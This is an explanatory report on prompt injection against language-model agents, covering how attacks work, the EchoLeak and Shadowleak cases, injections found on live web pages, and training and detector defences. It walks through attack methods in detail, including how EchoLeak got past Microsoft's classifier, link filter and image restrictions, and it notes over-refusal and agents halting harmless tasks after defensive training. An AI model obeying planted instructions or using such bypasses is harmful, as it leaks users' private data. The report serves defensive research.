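# Prompt injection and whether models that resist it still need separate detectors

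## How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the model follows instructions written by someone with no authority over the system. The instructions may be in an email, web page or shared document that the user wanted the model to read, but nobody with authority over the system wanted the model to act on them.

Prompt injection has become more serious as people have connected models to more software and accounts. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction produces a strange answer, but an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line, can act on the instruction by sending an email or running a command. Developers now train models to ignore planted instructions, and many also run a detector, a separate component that flags likely injections in incoming text. As this training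 improves, it becomes less obvious what the detector still adds.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a company might build a translation service by putting instructions before whatever the customer types, and a customer might type a new instruction instead of text to translate. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the system will later fetch for a different user, who is the victim. The attacker never has to interact with the system directly.

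Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules, usually to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. An injection may use jailbreak wording, but the requested action can be ordinary, such as forwarding an email. Such a request is a problem because of who is making it, so a filter that looks for harmful content won't catch it.

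Not all developers mean the same thing by "prompt injection". Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) use the term for instructions hidden in what a tool returns to the model. OpenAI's system cards also use it for users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. Resistance figures from the two companies may therefore measure different things, even when they have the same label.

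### One sequence of tokens

Suppose Dana, an office manager, asks her AI assistant to summarise an email from a caterer. The email confirms lunch for twelve on Thursday. Its last line, in small grey type, contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to end the summary by praising the caterer's lemon cake.

The application starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions: act as an office assistant, keep answers short, and use the mail tool when needed. It then adds Dana's request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to open the email. The application runs the call, appends the email's text as a tool result, and passes everything back to the model as a single sequence of tokens. Tokens are the short chunks of text, each with its own number, that a language model takes as input. This sequence is the context window, and it is the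 only information the model has about the situation.

The application separates the parts of the input with role markers, short codes that show where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and where a tool result starts. The markers are also tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and the model processes them with the same arithmetic. A careful application stops outsiders from inserting a genuine marker, but nothing in the standard design restricts the tokens after a tool-result marker more than the tokens after a system marker. The model has learned from examples which positions usually hold text it should follow. This tendency competes with an older and broader one, learned from an enormous range of training examples, to do what a clearly worded instruction asks.

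When the model reaches the end of Dana's summary, the probability of each next token depends on all the text before it, including the developer's request for brevity, Dana's request for a summary and the caterer's request for praise. If the model has learned to give instructions in tool results little enough weight, the summary ends with Thursday's lunch. Otherwise, it goes on to praise the caterer's cake. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes the failure as one of authority, which a model may grant to a sentence because of how it is phrased, when it should depend on where the sentence came from.

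Users often ask agents to follow instructions in documents, such as working through the items on a list or setting up a project the way its documentation describes. Training a model to ignore all instructions in tool results would be simple, but it would make the model much less useful. The model therefore has to decide whether to follow an instruction in a document based on what the user asked for, and it will sometimes decide wrongly.

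### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Applications query databases in a language called SQL, and a poorly written application builds each query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL where the form asks for a name can change what the query does, and can even make it delete a table. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the application sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The parser, the part of the database that turns text into operations, determines the command's structure from that text alone. The name arrives separately and is treated only as a value, so it can't change the command.

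In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection and hoped for the same remedy, with separate parameters for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate instruction and input fields, and its input field was still open to injection. In an April 2023 update, Willison called the remedy "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

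A language model has no parser in which to put a fix like the one for SQL injection. Text entered in separate fields of the programming interface still reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, and no grammar determines which parts are commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He describes detection, training and the marking of data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Engineers can remove the confusion from ordinary software, but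 he argues that with a language model they should assume it will remain and limit the damage.

His account of the mechanism is too absolute for trained models, which can and do learn to treat a tool result differently from a system prompt. But training doesn't guarantee that they always will. A parameterised query stops every injected string, whereas training stops only a share of them, and that share has to be measured. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from, which seems a fair description of the industry's current position.

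### The discoveries of 2022 and 2023

*Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes an early private report of prompt injection. Preamble, a security company, told OpenAI about the flaw on 3 May 2022, sent more examples the next day and suggested mitigations on 19 May. It published this record on 22 September, after the flaw had become public.

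On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples using GPT-3, then OpenAI's model. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to produce a joke instead. GPT-3 produced the joke. He then added a warning that the text might contain tricks the model must not fall for, and got the same result. Willison's post the following day called the attack "prompt injection", the name still used, though a Twitter user had used the phrase in May. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to mentions of remote work, and strangers soon got it to disclose its instructions and threaten the president.

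The same post by Willison includes an early example of a detector failing. Some readers had proposed asking a second model whether an injection had taken place. Marco Buono built an example in which the inspected text also instructed the detector to report no injection, and it reported none. A detector that is itself a general-purpose language model also reads the untrusted text, so it can fail for the same reason as the model it protects.

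All of these were direct injections, mostly by people playing with a bot in public. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described attacks from outside the conversation. Once an application retrieves outside text, anyone who can add to that text can reach the model without having access to it. The paper likened processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. In one setting, web page text hidden from human visitors steered the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The possible harms listed in the paper included data theft, fraud, biased summaries and worms, in which an assistant that reads and sends mail passes the injection on to the next mailbox. Several of these were speculative in early 2023, when few assistants could send anything.

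### What an attack needs

An indirect injection can do damage only under three conditions. The attacker needs an untrusted channel, which is a route for getting text into the model's context window. The model must then follow that text, and the system must be able to do something harmful as a result. The attack fails if any of these conditions is missing, so defenders can close or screen the channel, train the model not to follow injected text, or restrict the model's tools.

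The possible harm from an injection depends mostly on the assistant's tools. Dana's assistant can only write her a summary, so the worst outcome is misleading text. If it could also search her mailbox and send messages, the grey line could do more harm. Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" for data theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He doesn't include how well the model resists injection, and assumes that some attempts will succeed.

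### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' account of the discovery. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later described each stage of the attack and the defence that failed there.

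The injection arrived by email. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the organisation's material, including the employee's mailbox, and putting what it finds into the context window. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, but they can email an employee. The researchers' email was long enough and covered enough everyday office topics that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions.

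Microsoft ran classifiers to stop injections before they reached the model, but the researchers got past them by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or assistants. The result resembled a slightly officious work email, and a person would probably have missed it too. Ravia calls the bypass easy and attributes it to a shortage of realistic training data, adding that detecting such an email is inherently difficult but possible.

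The model then followed the attacker's instructions to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on a server the attacker controlled. The attacker had also instructed it not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen nothing pointing to the source.

The last stage was getting the data out, which Microsoft had two further controls to prevent. One removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The other stopped the employee's browser from loading images from unapproved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server. Because browsers load images automatically, the attack was "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that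 brought up the email.

Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known cases of the flaw being exploited against customers. The paper also describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw from the summer of 2025, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's research agent send mailbox data to an outside address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's company might have had no trace of the request in its logs.

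EchoLeak shows that one classifier missed an email written to get past it. The case is often cited as proof that detectors do not work, but it is too narrow to support that. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many cruder attempts the classifier had stopped. Aim Security also had a stake in the lesson, since Ravia's article ends by offering the company's own guardrails. The model was GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the case cannot show whether a current model would have followed the email. It does clearly show that the detector and the model failed on the same text, and that the later controls failed for unrelated, mundane reasons.

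### What people have planted on live web pages

Injections on the open web are mostly cruder than EchoLeak, which was made by professionals who had months to work on it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search for 3,963 stock phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. A review of the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. These counts are all lower bounds, because the search could find only wording anticipated in advance and would have missed the EchoLeak email.

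Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in Common Crawl, and much of what they wrote looks like self-defence against automated readers. Across the whole collection, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce junk. Copyright claims or attempts to prevent reuse of personal information appeared in 4,093, while 3,096 were meant to make AI visitors reveal themselves and 1,521 promoted something or sought good reviews. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. These counts can overlap because an injection can have more than one purpose. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Most were copied, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases.

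Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by giving 100 of the injected pages to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary. The model followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of runs where the page was given as plain text, a format that removes every sign that the instruction was hidden. The two closed-source models followed it in 0.6% of their runs. Rates were low in the longer formats partly because some models couldn't process the longest pages. In six runs, the model flagged the injection in its output but followed it anyway. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the test measured how often they followed planted text, not what an agent might have done next.

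Google scanned several Common Crawl editions and found a similar mix of pranks, search-engine promotion, notices telling AI systems to stay away, and a few clumsy attempts to steal data or delete files. It saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025, but it found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

More purposeful examples appeared during the year. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* described payloads that the security company Forcepoint had collected from live pages. One contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full directions for completing the transfer, so it could only work against an agent able to make payments. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported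 on two campaigns found by another security company, Zscaler. In the first, fake software documentation told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error. Zscaler ran its own test agent on the page with 26 models, and four made the payment.

The second campaign used a counterfeit of a well-known cryptocurrency service's site, with hidden text telling agents to treat it as authoritative. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but no model did when the genuine site was available for comparison. This is a borderline case of prompt injection, because a model trained to ignore every planted instruction might still accept the false claim that the site is real.

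These surveys are weak evidence about the worst case, because nearly all the text in them is generic, written without a particular target or defence in mind. An attacker who wants one company's data would tailor the text to that company's system, as Aim Labs did.

### How to read the measurements

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure can be far higher for the same model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and a hundred attempts, the chance is 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Near-copies of a failed message tend to fail again, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. Zscaler's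 figure of four in 26 is a share of models, so it is not comparable to the 1.6% from the summarising test.

It also matters whether the attacks could respond to the defence. Static attacks are fixed in advance. The hundred pages in that test were the same for all 13 models, and the people who wrote them had never seen the models' answers. Adaptive attacks change in response to the defence. Aim Labs met a classifier, a link filter and a browser restriction, and reworked its attack each time. A good score against static attacks is evidence of how well a defence handles the sort of text now on the web. It is weak evidence of how well the defence would handle a determined attacker, especially once developers have trained on the test material.

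Detectors also raise false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags, and even a tiny rate can cause trouble. The stock-phrase search of Common Crawl flagged 20,350 pages, and review found no injection on 10,674 of them, many of which were tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Across 1.2 billion addresses, that is a false-positive rate of roughly nine in a million, yet more than half of the flagged pages were harmless because real injections are so rare.

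A typical detector scores each input and flags those above a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Akinrele and Gowda stress that most real traffic is harmless, so even a modest false-positive rate can make a detector unusable. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to false alarms. If errors are independent, an agent that reads fifty harmless tool results behind a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

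## The case for training the model to resist

If a model reliably ignored planted instructions, an agent could do without a detector and its false alarms. Developers have been training models to do this since 2024, at first on fixed sets of example attacks and more recently on new attacks that other models generate.

### Advantages of building resistance into the model

A developer that sells access to a model doesn't know what its customers will build. One customer may connect the model to a mail account and another to a stock database through a home-made tool, and both may run it without a detector. Trained resistance is part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so every customer gets it. People who download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines also get whatever resistance it was trained to have. None of these users has to connect a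 detector to each source of outside text, pay for a second system, or wait for it to check each tool result.

The model also has the user's request in its context window. Suppose the caterer emails to ask how many vegetarians there are. If Dana asked only for a summary of the email, the assistant should not reply, but if she asked it to sort out the lunch order, replying is part of the job. The email is the same in both cases, so a detector that reads only the email cannot tell them apart. Some designs give the detector Dana's request too, but the model already has it, along with a record of everything it has done since.

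A trained model can also ignore an injected sentence and use the rest of the page, whereas many detectors block the whole tool result. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model from Google, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading planted injections. The undefended model carried out the attacker's task in 39.5% of attacked runs and finished the user's task in 64.0%. Adding Meta's detector PromptGuard 2 reduced successful attacks to 16.1% of runs, but also reduced finished user tasks to 42.9%. With the researchers' own training method and no detector, attacks succeeded in 1.0% of runs and the agent finished 80.5% of the users' tasks. The comparison covers only one detector and comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and a detector that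 removed only the offending text might leave fewer tasks unfinished.

### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI made an early attempt at this kind of training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, the model's own earlier outputs third and tool results last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

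The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher ones. A user of a car-sales chatbot may ask for answers in Spanish, but may not turn it into a gardening adviser. The researchers called these aligned and misaligned instructions, and made training examples of both. For aligned instructions, they had a model write a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split it into its parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't sensibly continue that way.

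For web pages, the researchers made the cruder assumption that every instruction found while browsing was misaligned. This is safe but rules out many things users want agents to do. They produced the examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. They rewarded an attacking model for planting text in search results that confused the model under attack. The attacking model was an early version of the automated attackers that OpenAI uses now.

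The researchers applied the training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that its defence improved by 63% against attempts to extract the system message and by over 30% against jailbreaks, which the training data did not include. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests (over-refusal), which the researchers expected more data to fix. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Both models are now obsolete, but the hierarchy is still in use, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels, with a training objective that accounts for how serious each violation is.

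### Reserved delimiters and simulated injections

Two months before OpenAI's scheme, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler one with only two levels, separating the developer's prompt from the data it applies to. The application passes both to ordinary software called the front end, which joins them with reserved tokens, called delimiters, that work like role markers. The front end also deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a delimiter.

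The deletion defends against what the researchers call a completion attack. The attacker's text contains a fake answer to the developer's prompt, followed by what looks like the start of a new request, so that the model continues as if the original job were done. The attack works best with the application's real delimiters, but after the deletion the attacker can only use imitations.

The delimiters are useful only if the model has learned what they mean. The researchers started with base models, which can continue a text but have not yet learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them on a mixture of ordinary requests and requests with a simulated injection. In the simulated injections, the data contained an extra instruction, and the target response answered the prompt and ignored it. The models learned to follow instructions only on the prompt side of the delimiter. An earlier defence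 called Jatmo required a separate fine-tuned model for each task, while a StruQ model can take any prompt.

StruQ brought the success rate of every hand-written attack tested below 2%, with little or no loss of usefulness. It did less well against attacks produced by automated search. On Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, the success rate of one method, which uses a second language model to rewrite the attack, fell from 97% to 9%. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the target model's internal calculations to find effective strings of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time. StruQ's training examples contained nothing like these strings.

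### Preference pairs

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced this weakness to StruQ's loss, the number that training minimizes. For each example the loss is −log *p*(y_w | x), where x is the input containing the injection, y_w is the response to the legitimate instruction, and *p* is the probability the model gives that response. The loss falls as the right response becomes more probable, but it doesn't include the wrong response. Raising the probability of one category in a two-category classifier lowers the other, but a language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, so the right one can gain probability while the one the attacker wants loses almost none.

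SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses. In one example, the developer's instruction is to write a Python function for the task described in the data, which is checking whether a number is prime. SecAlign picks a second example at random from the same public dataset, in this case a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and adds it to the end of the data. The preferred response, y_w, is the function, and the rejected response, y_l, is the dataset's answer to the second example, that dinosaurs are extinct. A short program can make each pair by joining strings, so nobody has to write attacks or judge responses. In about a tenth of the pairs, the program arranges the added text as a completion attack.

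The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model to prefer one response over another:

L = −log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Here π_θ is the model in training, θ stands for its adjustable weights, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The term π_θ(y_w | x) is the probability the model in training gives the whole response y_w, given x, and the other three probabilities work the same way. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set at 0.1, controls how far the model has to move from the frozen copy to reach a given loss. All logarithms are natural.

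At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is one half, the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

As an invented example, suppose the frozen copy gives the prime-number function a log-probability of −20 and the dinosaur answer −15, which makes the dinosaur answer about 150 times as likely. After some training, the log-probabilities are −18 and −45, so the function is now roughly 500 billion times as likely as the dinosaur answer. The function's log-probability has risen by 2 and the dinosaur answer's has fallen by 30. Multiplying these changes by β, which is 0.1 here, gives 0.2 and −3.0, a difference of 3.2. Since σ(3.2) is about 0.96, the loss is now about 0.04.

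StruQ's loss on the same example would have fallen only from 20 to 18, meaning the function's probability would have risen from about 2 in a billion to about 15 in a billion. That could happen without any change to the dinosaur answer. The researchers found a similar difference in a real model, Llama-7B. StruQ training lowered the average log-probability of the rejected responses to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without affecting the preferred responses.

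Two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, followed the strongest automated attacks 89% and 97% of the time without a defence. Training with StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and training with SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign had no measurable effect on how another model rated their ordinary answers, while StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points. The training also took little compute, since it adjusted less than 0.5% of the weights and ran on four graphics processors. However, the tests used single questions with short pieces of data, and the models had no tools or multi-step tasks.

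The loss also does not fully protect the model's usefulness, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. If training had lowered the log-probability of the function to −25 and that of the dinosaur answer to −52, the loss would still be 0.04, even though the right response had become less likely. The formula also does not cover inputs without an injection, so it does not directly preserve the model's ordinary behaviour on them.

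### Marking data inside the network

A delimiter marks the boundary between instructions and data only once, so the network has to carry that information forward to every token that follows. Instructional Segment Embedding, a defence developed at about the same time as SecAlign, marks each token instead. A language model first converts every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The defence adds a learned list of numbers to each embedding to show which part of the input the token came from.

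ASIDE, which Egor Zverev and colleagues introduced in 2025, rotates the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens alone. It takes the numbers in an embedding in pairs and turns each pair through 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, because a × (−b) + b × a = 0. The word "delete" therefore enters the network as a very different list of numbers when it comes from the caterer's email than when Dana types it. The rotation adds no weights to the model, but the developer still has to fine-tune the network to use the difference.

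This resembles the separate channels of a parameterised query more closely than a delimiter does. The application marks which tokens are data, and no wording in an email can change those marks. But the network still learns how to respond to them from examples. A fixed division between instructions and data also suits summarising better than it suits agents that work from documents.

### Training against an automated attacker

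StruQ and SecAlign train on simple injections made from templates. OpenAI now trains a model to invent the attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that datasets of human attacks are too small for this training, because a model soon learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to others. OpenAI built GPT-Red, the attacking model, from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models.

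GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models train against each other. In each round, the training system picks an ordinary agent task, a defender, and a place where an outsider could plausibly have written text, such as the body of an email or a region of a web page. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to upload a secret key. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, and can revise it many times based on what the defender did before submitting it. Automatic checks reject attacks that use powers a real outsider would lack, and the attacker gets no reward for rejected attacks. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it and the defender carries on with its task.

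Training rewards the attacker when the defender takes the action the attack was meant to cause. It rewards the defender for resisting and also for finishing the user's task, so a defender can't do well by stopping whenever something looks odd. As defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. In early rounds it mostly gave direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later it produced text that imitated the defender's private reasoning, which the defender treated as its own conclusions. In controlled experiments with smaller models, defenders trained against an attacker that was also being trained were more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker.

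OpenAI then tested the model on public competition scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors did so in 13%, according to OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried.

GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in that self-play. Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and mixed them with ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The researchers trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 also became more resistant in coding-agent scenarios, which the researchers had left out of training entirely. This supports the claim that trained resistance carries over to software the developer did not anticipate, although OpenAI's own attacker produced much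 of the test material.

OpenAI says the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, based on its own tests of general ability and over-refusal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, calls the new model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview mentions new robustness training and the company's latest internal attackers, mainly in discussing jailbreaks, and does not name GPT-Red.

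Training a model on a stronger attacker's prompts can leave it more vulnerable to new attacks than training it on a weaker attacker's. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, separately on the successful attacks of two automated attackers. PISmith succeeded 68.75% of the time during the attack stage and RL-Hammer 33.39%. After training, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. *PIPETTE* attributes this partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a trick that works tends to keep rewording it, and training on thousands of rewordings teaches the defender to resist only that trick.

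Their remedy is to break successful attacks down into recurring strategies and give the attacker extra reward for a success that the known strategies can't explain. OpenAI met the same problem in early experiments with a single defender and addressed it by using many defenders with different weaknesses. Both results suggest that the variety of training attacks matters at least as much as their success rate, so a developer's advertised success rate alone may not show how useful its attacks are for training.

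He et al. also criticise rewards that give a whole run a single score. That score doesn't show which step went wrong, so the model may learn to abandon the task or refuse the user whenever outside text looks suspicious. OpenAI's requirement that defenders finish the task should discourage this, but the reward still depends on the run's outcome. PIPETTE adds a training signal for each token, taken from a copy of the model.

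### Keeping the model useful

RAISED is also built around a signal for each token. Its developers, Dhouib and colleagues, began by measuring the side effects of earlier training methods. They fine-tuned Gemma in three ways on the same 5,000 attacked examples, then gave the models 500 ordinary questions with no injection. At every token of the answer, they compared each model's probabilities with those of the original Gemma. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which StruQ uses, shifted the probabilities 44 times as much as RAISED's method, and preference training like SecAlign's shifted them 29 times as much. The researchers say only that these shifts may have contributed to the loss of usefulness they saw elsewhere.

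The researchers also found that a model trained to resist injection can leave harmless tasks unfinished. In one test, a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. The site sent a verification code, which the agent could look up with its tools. The original model found the code and changed the password, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. The researchers attribute this to defensive training, which repeatedly penalises the model for acting on the contents of tool results and seldom rewards it for doing so when it should. In their account, the model learns to treat tool results only as information.

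RAISED first has a frozen copy of the model create the training material. The copy writes small simulated environments, each with working tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the request has been met. Many requests can be completed only by acting on legitimate guidance in a tool result. The copy solves the tasks, and the system records the probabilities the copy gave to possible next tokens at every step. In a separate role, the copy writes injections and chooses where to put them in the tool results, without access to the user's request.

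A second copy, the student, then trains on these runs, sometimes with the injections and sometimes without. Its target is always the set of probabilities recorded from the clean run. For one run, the loss is:

L(θ) = Σ_i KL( q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h′_i) )

The sum runs over every position i where the model wrote a token. Here q_i is the frozen copy's recorded next-token probabilities, h′_i is the student's context so far, with or without injections, and p_θ(· | h′_i) is the student's next-token probabilities given that context. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It adds up q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) ) over the possible tokens v, and is zero only when the two sets match.

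In the case of Dana's email, suppose the frozen copy has read the version without the line about cake and summarised the lunch order. It gives a 90% probability to ending the summary and 10% to continuing. The student has read the version with the line about cake, and gives 60% to ending and 40% to continuing. The divergence at that position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and training pushes the student back towards 90%. If the email also contained something the assistant needed to do its job, the frozen copy would have acted on it in the clean run, and the student would learn to do the same.

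The Instruction Hierarchy (2024) had already trained models to answer as if the planted text were absent. RAISED trains the student to match the full set of probabilities, whereas the older method used one finished answer. RAISED also includes clean runs to help preserve the student's original behavior.

Gemma completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks before training and 83.5% after RAISED. With SecAlign++, an improved version of SecAlign that stopped attacks about equally well, it completed 77.3%. The gap was wider on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside content often includes legitimate instructions. There the original model completed 61.7% of harmless tasks, the RAISED model 60.0% and the SecAlign++ model 45.6%. The main results for a second model, Nemotron, were similarly good, though RAISED lowered its scores by a few points on two other tests of tool use. All the attacks were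 static, and the student copies the original model's mistakes along with the rest of its behaviour.

### The lack of a guarantee

The main objection is that training only changes probabilities. It can't rule out a harmful response, and nobody can check every input an attacker might write. Training can also transfer badly. For example, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that injections on one benchmark's coding tasks succeeded 82% of the time against a SecAlign model and 83% against an undefended one.

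Newer training transfers better, but some attacks still get through. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that about 3.8% of GPT-Red's stronger injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the risk adds up over hundreds of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give an attacker about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues note that their tests left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the real rate should be lower. They write that robustness "remains far from solved".

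Defenders of training reply that a guarantee would require a fixed rule about which text the model may act on, and that such a rule would make agents worse at their jobs. A parameterised query can be strict because a customer's name is never a command, but Dana's emails may contain requests she wants carried out, and someone or something has to judge which ones those are. That judgement can be wrong, but it can improve, and OpenAI expects each new model to provide a better attacker for training the next. Meanwhile, a lower success rate makes attackers spend more effort for each victim.

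This reply is convincing for most everyday uses, where an attacker gets few tries and a mistake can be fixed. It is much weaker for an agent that can make payments or send confidential files, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. OpenAI itself says it will keep using layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside GPT-Red, and Dhouib and colleagues write that RAISED is no substitute for access control or for restricting what an agent's tools can do.

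## The case for a separate detector

If a patient attacker needs to succeed only once, an operator may want a safeguard that can stop an attack when the model would have followed the injected instructions. This could be a detector, which inspects text before the model reads it, or an action check, which inspects the model's proposed actions before the application carries them out.

### From tool result to response

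Suppose Dana's assistant can now search her mailbox and send messages, and the grey line in the caterer's email asks for copies of her invoices. The application fetches the email and sends its text to the detector before adding any of it to the context window. The detector returns a score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold at 0.9, so the detector flags the email, and the application has to handle it.

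A separate detector can block the email. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe a travel-planning agent that fetches a poisoned review page. Their open-source framework, published by Meta, drops the page, and the agent can carry on with other sites. But Dana has only one email from her caterer, so blocking it would lose her the lunch order.

The application can instead remove the injected text and pass on the rest. Some tools find the injected text by repeatedly splitting the document and testing the parts, while others have a language model rewrite the whole document without it. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches as slow and proposes a faster alternative.

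A third option is to pass on the full email with a warning. The RedVisor paper tested this by adding a correct analysis of each injection to the context of three small open-weight models. No attack in any of five standard categories succeeded. This is an upper limit on what warnings can achieve, because real detectors miss some attacks and give no warning about them.

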